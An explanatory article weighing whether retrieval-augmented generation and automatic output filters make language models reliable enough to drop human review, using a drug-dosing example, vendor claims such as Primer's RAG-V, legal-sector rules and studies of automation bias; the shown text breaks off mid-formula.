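# Whether retrieval and output filtering make language models reliable enough for mission-critical work without human review

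## How retrieval and output filters work, and what reliable enough means

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write answers. Companies now build these models into products for medicine, finance and law, where a wrong answer can be expensive or dangerous. Models sometimes produce false statements worded as confidently as true ones, and the usual remedies are retrieval and output filtering. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. An output filter is any automatic check that passes, blocks, flags or rewrites the model's text after it is generated.

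People disagree about whether retrieval and output filtering together make it safe to stop having a person check each result. The dispute matters most for mission-critical work, where one undetected error can cause serious harm or loss. Some think retrieval and automatic checking are already enough, some want a person to check every output, and others would phase out human review as evidence comes in.

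### Why a model writes fluent falsehoods

Training adjusts a model until its text resembles the text it was trained on. Grammar, tone and the usual shape of a dosing instruction recur often in that text, so models reproduce them very well, but a particular fact may appear only once or not at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast spelling, which follows patterns, with birthdays, which don't. A model asked for a birthday still produces a likely-looking date. Because a wrong date has the same form as the right one, the reader cannot tell from the sentence whether it is correct.

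The model could write "I don't know" instead, but most tests give that answer no credit, so developers who tune a model for high scores also tune it to guess. The result is usually called hallucination, meaning a statement presented as fact that is false or that the cited source does not support.

Retrieval also supplies information that a model didn't learn in training, either because it is newer than the training data or because it is private. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives yesterday's news and a client's files as examples. A hospital's own prescribing guideline is another.

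### From question to cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and the basic design, building on earlier systems that paired a model with a search component. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, found the few passages closest to each question, and joined each passage to the question as input for a text generator. The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* was then a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

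$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the search component's estimate of how relevant the passage is, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the two components together. Tang and colleagues describe today's cruder default, in which software pastes the retrieved passages into the prompt of an already trained model without changing the model.

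Suppose a doctor types, "What is the maximum daily dose of drug K for an adult?" The relevant lines of the hospital's current guideline are: "Adults: no more than 60 mg of drug K in 24 hours. In severe kidney disease, no more than 20 mg in 24 hours." The patient has severe kidney disease, but the doctor hasn't mentioned it, so a good answer gives both limits.

Before the doctor asks anything, software has split the guideline into passages, or chunks. Cutting every few hundred words is quick, but it can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a passage about typhoons that mentioned only "the country", so a search about the Philippines ranked it low. A cut between the two sentences on drug K would cause the same problem, because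 the sentence on kidney disease does not name the drug. Designers reduce the risk by letting passages overlap or by cutting at headings.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The vectors go into an index beside the original text. When the doctor's question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too and retrieves the passages with the closest vectors. This lets a passage about a "ceiling dose" match a question about a "maximum dose". Keyword search is often safer for rare names and codes, according to Tang and colleagues, and drug names fall into this category. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

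The search is fast and rough, so a re-ranking model scores each candidate passage together with the question, and only the top few go forward. Software then builds a prompt, which typically contains an instruction to answer from the passages alone and to decline if they don't contain the answer, followed by the passages and the question. In the seven-stage pipeline that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the model's reply includes a citation for each claim. In the doctor's case, the citation would point to the guideline's section on drug K. Readers can use the citation to check the claim, but it doesn't prove that the passage supports it, because the model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its reply.

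In the systems described so far, the designer fixes the order of the steps. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that if the one search goes wrong, the model cannot search again, and the error carries through to the answer. In newer "agentic" systems, the model controls the search, so it can reword the query, search again and decide when it has enough information. This repairs some bad searches but introduces a new failure, in which the model stops searching too soon.

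### What each filter compares the text with

The term "output filter" covers tools that have little in common, and the useful question about each is what it checks the text against.

The simplest filters use fixed rules, which compare the text with a word list, a pattern or a table of permitted values. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate version that looks for contradictions between the answer and a trusted database. With a fixed rule, the hospital could block every reply that gives more than 60 mg for drug K. That rule would stop a reply giving 600 mg, but it would let 60 mg through for a patient whose limit is 20 mg.

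Safety classifiers are models trained to recognise kinds of harmful content. Microsoft's documentation for its AI development platform lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm among the categories. A politely worded answer that gives the wrong drug dose falls under none of these, so a vendor's assurance that a product "has safety filters" may have no bearing on whether its answers are right.

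Claim-by-claim checks address the problem much more directly. *WinSyn* (2026), which describes a way to test question-answering systems for businesses, includes instructions for one. The checking model breaks the answer into separate claims, looks for support for each in the retrieved passages, and marks each claim supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score is the number of supported claims plus half the partially supported ones, divided by the total. An answer with three supported claims and one invented one scores 0.75. If a designer used that score as a filter with a cut-off of 0.7, the answer would pass even if the invented claim was a drug dose.

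Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a filter of this kind. Its manual, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, gives the example of a source text that names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model answers "London", the answer gets a low grounding score. If the model instead answers that London is the capital of the UK, the answer scores well on grounding but lower on relevance. The customer sets the minimum scores an answer must reach. A higher minimum blocks more wrong answers but also more right ones, so judging a filter requires both its recall (the share of wrong answers it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of right answers it flags).

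Blocking is only one response to a low score. The system in *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026) lets the model rewrite a failed answer once, using the checker's feedback, and refuses to answer if the rewrite also fails. Refusing to answer or passing the case to a person is called abstention.

Claim checks often rely on a second language model as judge. The judge can also assess an answer against broader written criteria, such as whether it addresses the question. It picks up subtleties that rules miss, but *HalluScan* (2026) notes that the judge is also prone to hallucination.

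Agreement checks need no source document. The system asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers, on the theory that factual answers stay the same while guesses vary. One variant, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers differ in meaning rather than in wording. The theory fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) observes. This could easily happen if every prompt contains the same bad passage.

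Formal logic checks compare the answer with rules written in a mathematical language. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a version in which software extracts rules and variables from a policy document, a language model translates each question and answer into those variables, and a program tests whether the answer follows from the rules. The test is a mathematical proof, but it covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of an answer that lets a student hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the check can return "valid". The translation can also be wrong, and *Sequent-Prover* (2026) warns that a solver given a garbled version of the problem may return a valid result for the wrong problem.

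### Five ways to get the dose wrong

The doctor's question can go astray at several points, and the wrong answers look much alike on the screen.

Suppose first that the search does not find the passage, perhaps because the guideline lists drug K under a brand name. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, describe a similar failure, in which the right document exists but ranks too low to reach the model. The system should abstain, but it may instead give a figure it learned in training, say 100 mg.

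The retrieved passage can also be outdated. Suppose the hospital lowered the dose limit from 80 mg to 60 mg last year but left the old edition in the index. The model may then answer 80 mg and accurately cite a document that no longer applies. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) lists outdated passages among the standard retrieval failures. Leung and colleagues, who sort pipeline errors into 16 types, deliberately exclude faults in the document collection, so an error count based on their scheme would miss the 80 mg answer.

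The model can also make a comprehension error, in which it has the right passage but misreads it. For example, it writes that adults may have 20 mg, or 60 mg in severe kidney disease. Both doses are in the guideline, but the model has swapped which patients they apply to. Leung and colleagues describe a similar error with court records, in which a model merged the facts about two defendants.

A model that answers "60 mg in 24 hours" and leaves out the exception also makes a comprehension error, but one that is harder to notice. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) classifies this as an incomplete answer, in which the model omits a caveat, constraint or condition from a passage that the search found.

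The filter is the last stage that can fail. A claim check has a fair chance of catching the invented 100 mg and the swapped limits, because the retrieved passages support neither. It would pass the outdated 80 mg, because the retrieved passage supports it. It would probably also miss the omitted exception, because it scores only the claims an answer makes. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* describes a separate measure for completeness, but that measure requires the correct answer for comparison, which nobody on a live ward has yet. A logic check could do better at catching the omission if whoever set it up included kidney function among the variables.

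### Coherent, grounded and true

Three properties that people often lump together as "quality" help distinguish these failures. Coherence is how well a text fits together and reads. Microsoft describes its automatic coherence score as independent of factual correctness. An answer is grounded if the retrieved source supports it. An answer is true if it matches the facts, which in the doctor's case means the dose that is actually safe. For simplicity, the table treats the current guideline as correct about that dose.

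| Answer about drug K | Coherent | Grounded | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg, passage not found | Yes | No | No |
| 80 mg, from the old edition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits swapped between patients | Yes | No | No |
| 60 mg, exception left out | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | Not for this patient |
| Both limits right, but from training data with no passage retrieved | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer in the bottom row is correct but ungrounded. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which scores correctness and grounding separately, counts such an answer as the failure a retrieval system exists to prevent, because the reader has no way to trace it. Every answer in the table is coherent, so coherence doesn't help the doctor tell them apart.

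### Review, and other kinds of oversight

"A human in the loop" can mean several arrangements that offer quite different protection. Human review strictly means that a person checks each output before it takes effect. In the hospital, a pharmacist would compare every answer with the guideline before the doctor acted on it. Human oversight is broader and covers any arrangement in which people watch, sample, stop or correct a system.

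Sampling provides oversight without review because a person checks some of the answers only after they have been used. If the pharmacist reads fifty of last week's answers every Monday, the hospital may discover that the old edition is still in the index, but by then some patients will have had the 80 mg. Escalation sends selected cases to a person, usually those with a low filter score. This saves a lot of labour, but it works only as well as the filter. "60 mg in 24 hours" would score high on grounding, so it would never reach the pharmacist. A manager who can switch the system off also provides oversight, but only after someone notices a reason to do so.

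### Reliable enough for what?

Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly in real use and how severe its failures are. Because severity matters, a single percentage can't show whether a system is reliable enough. Imagine a hospital assistant that answers 200 questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, or about one every five days. Those errors matter little if the questions are about canteen opening hours, but if they are about dose limits, the hospital needs to know which answers are wrong, how far off they are, and whether anyone would notice before a patient took the wrong dose.

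Designers already make this judgement when they set a filter's threshold. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* suggests a high threshold for a customer-facing finance application, where inaccuracy is less tolerable, even though more answers will be blocked. Blocking answers also has a downside, because a doctor who gets no reply still has to decide on a dose.

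The system should therefore be compared with what the doctor would do without it. A pharmacist who answers the phone at once sets a higher standard than a tired search through a long PDF or a half-remembered figure, since people also misread guidelines and forget exceptions. Error rates alone don't make the comparison fair, because tired doctors tend to make different mistakes on different nights, while a system with the old edition in its index can give everyone who asks the same wrong dose of 80 mg until somebody removes that edition.

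## The view that retrieval plus automatic checking is enough

If a pharmacist checks every answer about drug K, the hospital loses much of the time the system was supposed to save. John Bohannon, vice president for data science at the software company Primer, makes this complaint in *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less* (Breaking Defense, 2024), a sponsored post about Primer's product. If a tool is wrong one time in ten, its user has to check everything, which Bohannon calls a "deal breaker".

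On this view, retrieval supplies the facts, an automatic check removes the mistakes, and users can act on the answer without verifying each statement. Sellers seldom say this outright. They usually say that users can trust or rely on the output, which means much the same thing if the alternative is checking every answer. Primer's RAG-Verification (RAG-V), which the company offers to the US Army, is a detailed example of this approach.

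### How Primer's checker works

In *Introducing RAG-Verification*, Bohannon claims that RAG-V makes AI "reliable enough for the Army's mission-critical use". The document is undated, but it treats GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best models available, which places it around 2024. Bohannon compares RAG-V to a newspaper's fact-checking department, where someone checks each statement in an article against its source.

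Its running example is the question "Are UK special forces operating in Ukraine?" The search finds two news items. The first, from April 2023, reports leaked US military documents according to which Britain had sent as many as 50 special forces personnel. In the second, from April 2024, Russia's security service, the FSB, says it stopped British special forces from helping to land Ukrainian sabotage troops on a sandbar in the Black Sea. The FSB also says it caught a senior member of Ukraine's naval special forces. The model writes a two-sentence answer with a citation for each item, and RAG-V then works through these steps:

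1. The system splits the answer into separate factual claims, each tied to the source it cites. The answer about Ukraine yields four.
2. For each claim, a language model receives the question, the full answer, the claim and the cited source. It gives a yes or no verdict on whether the source supports the claim, and explains why.
3. If any verdict is no, the system puts the question, the sources, the answer and the explanation into an error report.
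4. The model uses the report to rewrite the faulty sentences and leaves the rest alone.
5. The whole text goes through the check again, and the cycle repeats until the check finds no errors.

Splitting the answer makes each check simpler and saves time because the checks can run in parallel. Bohannon says four claims take 4 seconds this way instead of 40. Primer's *The art of error correction with RAG-V* (2024) explains why the system rewrites single sentences. Deleting a faulty sentence can leave the answer incomplete or change the meaning of the surrounding paragraph. Rewriting the whole answer generally works but wastes effort, because most errors require correcting only one sentence.

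In Bohannon's example of an error, the model writes that the FSB accused Ukrainian special forces of assisting a failed British operation, when in the source the British were assisting the Ukrainians. The checker rejects the claim and explains that the roles are reversed. The model had the right source but misread it, so RAG-V is aimed at mistakes that retrieval does not prevent. A defence of automatic checking needs a tool that can deal with such mistakes.

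Bohannon calls the reversal a "hard fail" because it changes what the answer claims. A "soft fail" is a detail that the model adds from its training and that isn't in the retrieved text. In the example, RAG-V flags the model's explanation that the FSB is Russia's federal security service, which is true but isn't in either news item. Bohannon defends this strictness by arguing that a model that guesses correctly about the FSB may guess wrongly about military jargon. The drawback is that RAG-V flags some true statements, and the document doesn't report how often.

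The document also contains a mistake of the kind it warns about. One of the four claims in its splitting example is that the FSB alleges it apprehended British special forces, but according to the source, the captive was Ukrainian. This suggests how easily people can miss a swapped role. It isn't evidence that RAG-V would miss the mistake, because the document shows no verdict on that claim.

### From one error in ten to one in a thousand

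Bohannon reports that retrieval systems built on the best models then available made errors about 10% of the time, and that RAG-V cuts this to 0.1%. One rewrite fixes the vast majority of detected errors, and Primer had never seen an answer need more than six. Bohannon expects the error rate to keep falling as models improve. If the rates apply to whole answers, an analyst who asks 50 questions a day would go from five wrong answers a day to one every 20 working days. A commander might then understandably stop asking for a check on each answer.

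The document doesn't specify what questions were used to get these numbers, how many there were, or who graded the answers. In a July blog post, Primer (2024) put GPT-4's error rate at 5% to 10%, citing its own automated fact-checking pipeline. If that pipeline also produced the 0.1% figure, it would have counted any error it couldn't detect as a correct answer. Demonstrating a rate that low would also take thousands of graded answers.

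The document also does not define "error". If the 10% includes soft fails, some of the improvement comes from removing true statements. If the 0.1% is per claim rather than per answer, a report with 50 claims would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

Bohannon also doesn't say whether omissions counted. According to the 2023 news item, it is unclear whether British numbers stayed at the reported level, which matters to someone asking whether the forces are there now. The model's answer omits this caveat. RAG-V would not flag the omission, for the same reason that a claim check would miss drug K's kidney exception.

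Primer's other figures differ from these. Its leaflet *RAG-Verification* shows errors falling from 9% to 0.3% with GPT-4o, a thirtyfold drop, but also advertises a reduction of "as much as 100X". An October 2024 press release (Primer, 2024) says RAG-V catches over 99% of errors. Two days later, *Primer AI introduces ‘near-zero hallucination’ update to AI platform* (Ceder, 2024) quoted Primer's chief executive, Sean Moriarty, on a drop from 10% to 0.3%, which would mean catching about 97%. The version of Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) now online says RAG-V cuts the hallucination rate "in half".

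The company has since stopped promoting specific percentages. An editor's note above both the press release and Primer's copy of Ceder's article now explains that Primer has shifted its emphasis to transparency, traceability and reduced risk. Primer promised a research paper in *RAG-V* (2024), but none seems to have appeared. The download page for the Army document, Primer's *Ensuring trustworthy AI for Army intelligence and operations*, also describes a more modest role for RAG-V, which flags unsupported claims while human users verify critical information. All of this comes from the company selling the product, so it is good evidence of what Primer has claimed but can't establish how often RAG-V is right.

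### The promise of hallucination-free law

Legal publishers had already made similar bold promises and later qualified them. In 2023 Casetext launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on GPT-4. Casetext's *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* argues that GPT-4 already reasoned well enough for legal work and that "the chief issue is memory". Casetext connected the model to its legal database and instructed it to answer from actual passages or not at all, an approach it described as "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The company says its staff also spent over 4,000 hours refining the instructions, using about 30,000 legal questions.

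LexisNexis, one of the two big legal research publishers, launched an assistant later that year, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The other, Thomson Reuters, owns the research service Westlaw and later bought Casetext. A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?* and noted that none of the companies had given clear evidence for them. In the paper's own test, tools from the two publishers hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

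Vendors then narrowed their promises. Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, writes for LexisNexis that the promise is "not perfection" and covers only citations that carry a link. A link can show that a case exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024) that its research tool was about 90% accurate, and Ju, in *Retrieval-augmented generation in legal tech*, now puts the company's newer product above 95%. Both figures come from the company, and even the higher one allows up to one wrong answer in twenty.

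Some lawyers trusted the tools anyway. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted filing legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker, which lists 2,203 court cases in which AI hallucinations have turned up, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that many people file what a model writes without checking it, but it is a poor measure of the tools' accuracy because it isn't limited to tools with retrieval and would rise with wider use even if the tools improved.

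### Retrieval as a structural solution

In the academic version of the argument, the fault lies in how models store knowledge. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, 2026), an article by a student editor of the Georgetown Law Technology Review, compares training to compressing a video. A viewer of the compressed video can still recognise a distant car but can't read its number plate. A trained model likewise keeps the gist of a legal rule but loses the link to the case it came from. If a lawyer asks for the citation, the model can only guess, and better instructions can't recover information it never stored.

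Zhang proposes retrieval, which separates knowledge from reasoning by keeping the documents outside the model. The model then either cites a passage for each sentence or responds that it can't find the answer. Zhang describes the resulting reliability as "baked into the architecture".

However, one part of that architecture is only an instruction in the prompt. Zhang writes that the prompt "forces" the model to stay with the evidence, but Bohannon built RAG-V because models don't always follow such prompts. Zhang also concedes that a system can accurately summarise the wrong document, overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt, or lose track of an argument that runs across several passages. Zhang's conclusion still includes human verification, and Zhang argues only that reliable legal AI needs retrieval, not that retrieval makes review unnecessary.

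In *Reliability by design*, Dantart (2026) tries to measure what the architecture achieves. Twelve models from late 2025 each drafted answers to 75 tasks in Spanish law under three conditions, producing 2,700 drafts. Two experienced lawyers assessed each draft without knowing which system had produced it. They counted a citation as false if the source didn't exist, if the details were wrong, or if the source didn't support the argument. Without retrieval, 26.8% of citations were false, compared with 8.3% with basic retrieval. An advanced system with better search, re-ranking and self-checking reportedly reduced this to 0.046%.

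The paper's inconsistencies weaken what would otherwise be the best evidence for this view. Its breakdown by model gives the advanced system average rates between 0.11% and 0.19%, which can't average out to 0.046%. The breakdown is also labeled "simulated empirical variability", and according to the limitations section, the study didn't explore self-critique loops, although the advanced system supposedly relied on one. The 0.046% figure is therefore weak evidence. Dantart, too, keeps a lawyer in the process, whose job changes from looking for invented cases to checking whether the model has interpreted real ones correctly.

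### The argument in four premises

The argument that retrieval and automatic checking are enough has four premises. Most errors come from missing information, so retrieval prevents most of them. Checking an answer is easier than writing one, so an automatic check can catch most of the rest. Designers can keep adding checks until few errors get through. People make mistakes too, so the system only has to make fewer mistakes than a person would. Someone who accepts all four premises has good reason to stop having people review each output.

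Casetext and Zhang both assume that models err because they lack information, which fits the way models guess at birthdays. If Dantart's data are sound, though, supplying the document seems to prevent invention far better than misreading. Invented sources made up 48.1% of false citations without retrieval and 2.5% with it. With retrieval, 75.3% of false citations were real sources that the model had misrepresented. So a test of their assumption should check whether retrieval also stops models from misreading sources.

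The premise that checking is easier than writing is intuitively plausible. A writer must select facts, combine them and phrase the result, while a checker answers yes or no about one claim with the source in view. Primer says that fact-checking is "well within" the ability of language models if designers break it into steps. But to decide who assisted whom off the Black Sea coast, the checker must correctly interpret the same sentence that the writer misinterpreted. Whether it usually does is part of the broader question of whether output filters can catch the errors that remain.

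Extra checks help most when they miss different errors, and a model that checks its own work may well repeat its own misreading. According to Wellen, every prompt to the LexisNexis assistant passes through at least five checkpoints. Mishra and colleagues describe a more thorough design, in which the system drafts an answer, extracts the claims, searches for new evidence on each one and then revises. This roughly doubles the waiting time, and it can't correct a claim if the correct information is missing from the document collection, so repeated checks against the old drug K guideline wouldn't help.

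Some prominent supporters of this view compare models with people. Moriarty told Ceder that "our present world is not a zero-defect world". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in May 2025, saying he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways" (BusinessGhana, *AI models hallucinate less than humans*). Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) limits the claim to well-defined factual settings. A reviewer who knows the usual human mistakes may not think to look for the surprising ones. Testing the comparison requires measuring how well human reviewers perform, then deciding how much evidence would justify removing them. Primer's Army document doesn't help with either, because it gives no error rate for human analysts doing the same work.

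## The view that a person must review each output, and how well such review works

Zhang and Dantart both make strong claims for retrieval, but both still have a lawyer check the result. Many professionals and regulators regard that check as the real safeguard and think retrieval and filters only reduce the number of errors reviewers have to catch. They believe nobody should act on a model's answer in mission-critical work until a person has reviewed it. The main difficulty is that reviewers also miss errors, sometimes a large share of them.

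### Why keep a reviewer

Retrieval changes the text in a model's prompt without changing how the model processes it. Even with the passage on drug K in the prompt, the model can still swap the two limits or leave out the kidney exception, and a better search would not fix those errors. Dantart's data also suggest this, though they may be weak evidence.

Citations can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. A doctor who sees "60 mg in 24 hours" with a link to the right section of the guideline has less reason to look it up than one who sees the figure alone. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that AI errors have caught out so many lawyers because the proofreading skills they developed over their careers don't suit such errors. A hurried colleague's mistake often comes with clumsy wording or a half-finished reference, while a model's mistake comes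 in clean prose with a complete citation. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the text with the source instead of reading it for sense.

Reviewing only a sample of answers works poorly when the worst errors are rare. The hospital assistant answers 200 questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. If a pharmacist samples 50 of the week's 1,400 answers, the chance of seeing any wrong answer is about 5%, so a one-off mistake about drug K will probably reach the patient. Only reading all 1,400 answers guarantees the pharmacist a chance to stop it.

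Patients and courts can also hold a person responsible, but not software. A pharmacist who may have to explain a wrong dose has a reason to check the dose. Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI time saver or time drain* reports that Timothy Burdick, a physician who helped develop a system for drafting messages to patients, thinks physician oversight will always be necessary. Utah's medical board has objected to the state's prescription pilot.

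The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, though, because someone can answer for a result without reading every output. A hospital can be liable for a faulty infusion pump without anyone checking each drop, and it could accept liability for a language model too. The other three arguments concern review more directly, but they would be weaker if models learned to read reliably.

### What the professional and legal rules require

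The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its supervision guidance on 12 June 2026. An SRA news release (2026) links the update to *Mazur*, a Court of Appeal ruling about who may conduct litigation. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the guidance grew from nine pages to 24, and the SRA now accepts that staff who aren't authorised lawyers may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer who supervises them and keeps responsibility. Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law* reports that the SRA also expanded the guidance in relation to AI.

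Under the guidance, supervision has to suit the risk and complexity of the work, and supervisors remain accountable for what others do under them. *Lawyers Covered* (2026), from the law firm RPC, stresses that supervision structures on paper are not enough. By that standard, a partner who signs an AI-assisted draft without reading it has not supervised it.

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice that followed in August, is stricter about court documents. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Finding the case in a database meets only some of these requirements, because someone has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. Solicitors who supervise juniors may also be in breach if false citations get through without adequate review, and blaming the AI is no defence. The notice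 draws on *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court judgment in which a solicitor and a barrister faced a costs application and referral to their regulators over invented cases.

However, the SRA doesn't require a person to read every AI output in a law firm. It sets the standard of work and lets firms decide how to meet it, using what the notice calls "a proportionate, risk-based approach". A firm could reasonably sample routine internal summaries, but it would struggle to justify checking only a sample of the citations in a court filing. Some firms go further. DWF's *Prompt review repeat a guide to AI for trainees and junior solicitors* tells them to check every authority, quote, source and factual statement before a supervisor reviews the work again. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state's court rules now require verification that the authorities in a filing exist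 and that the citations are accurate.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too heavily on it.

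In most cases, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a system rather than human approval of each decision, although people often cite it as requiring such approval. A bank employee who monitors a credit-scoring system and can override it might satisfy the article without checking every score. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows some exemptions from this rule for policing and border control.

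Article 14 is not yet binding. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists it among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone, and the final amendments are now in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the new date for Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

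### Automation bias

Article 14 warns about automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in aviation, long before language models existed.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pharmacist approves the swapped limits for drug K. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. The missing kidney exception could easily cause an error of omission, since nothing on the screen would prompt the pharmacist to think of kidneys.

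*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 that tested whether physicians trained in AI are still misled by its errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

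Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If these scores average all six cases, including the three with sound advice, the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the difference between the averages. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it.

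The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a different simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, that did make this comparison. It found that correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved unaided.

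The way a system presents its answer also affects how people check it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

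Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list, but either difference could be due to chance. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. The rate was about 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis and 30% with the step-by-step reasoning.

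These percentages rest on few cases, because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 wrong in each format. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without help. Radiologists did better with the step-by-step format partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it used that format. On cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally good or bad in every format, Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the step-by-step reasoning. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a list of diagnoses can mislead radiologists than that an explanation protects them from GPT-4's errors.

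Experienced reviewers are better at catching wrong AI suggestions, but many still miss them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

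All these experiments contained far more errors than a good system would produce in use, which could have affected the results in either direction. Participants who notice several bad suggestions in an hour may grow suspicious, while a pharmacist who has approved 900 correct answers in a row may stop checking. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants checking labels suggested by an AI were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors.

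Professionals don't always defer to machines. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who see a computer-generated risk score for a defendant, and finds that the scores have at most a very modest effect on their decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. But a judge treats the score as one factor among many, whereas a reviewer with a finished draft has to look for a reason to disagree with it, which probably encourages agreement.

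### Could a reviewer make a good system worse?

Some doctors now ask the question in the title of Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may replace right answers with wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. However, physicians using AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

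A little arithmetic clarifies when this is a problem. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is

$$p(1-d)+(1-p)f$$

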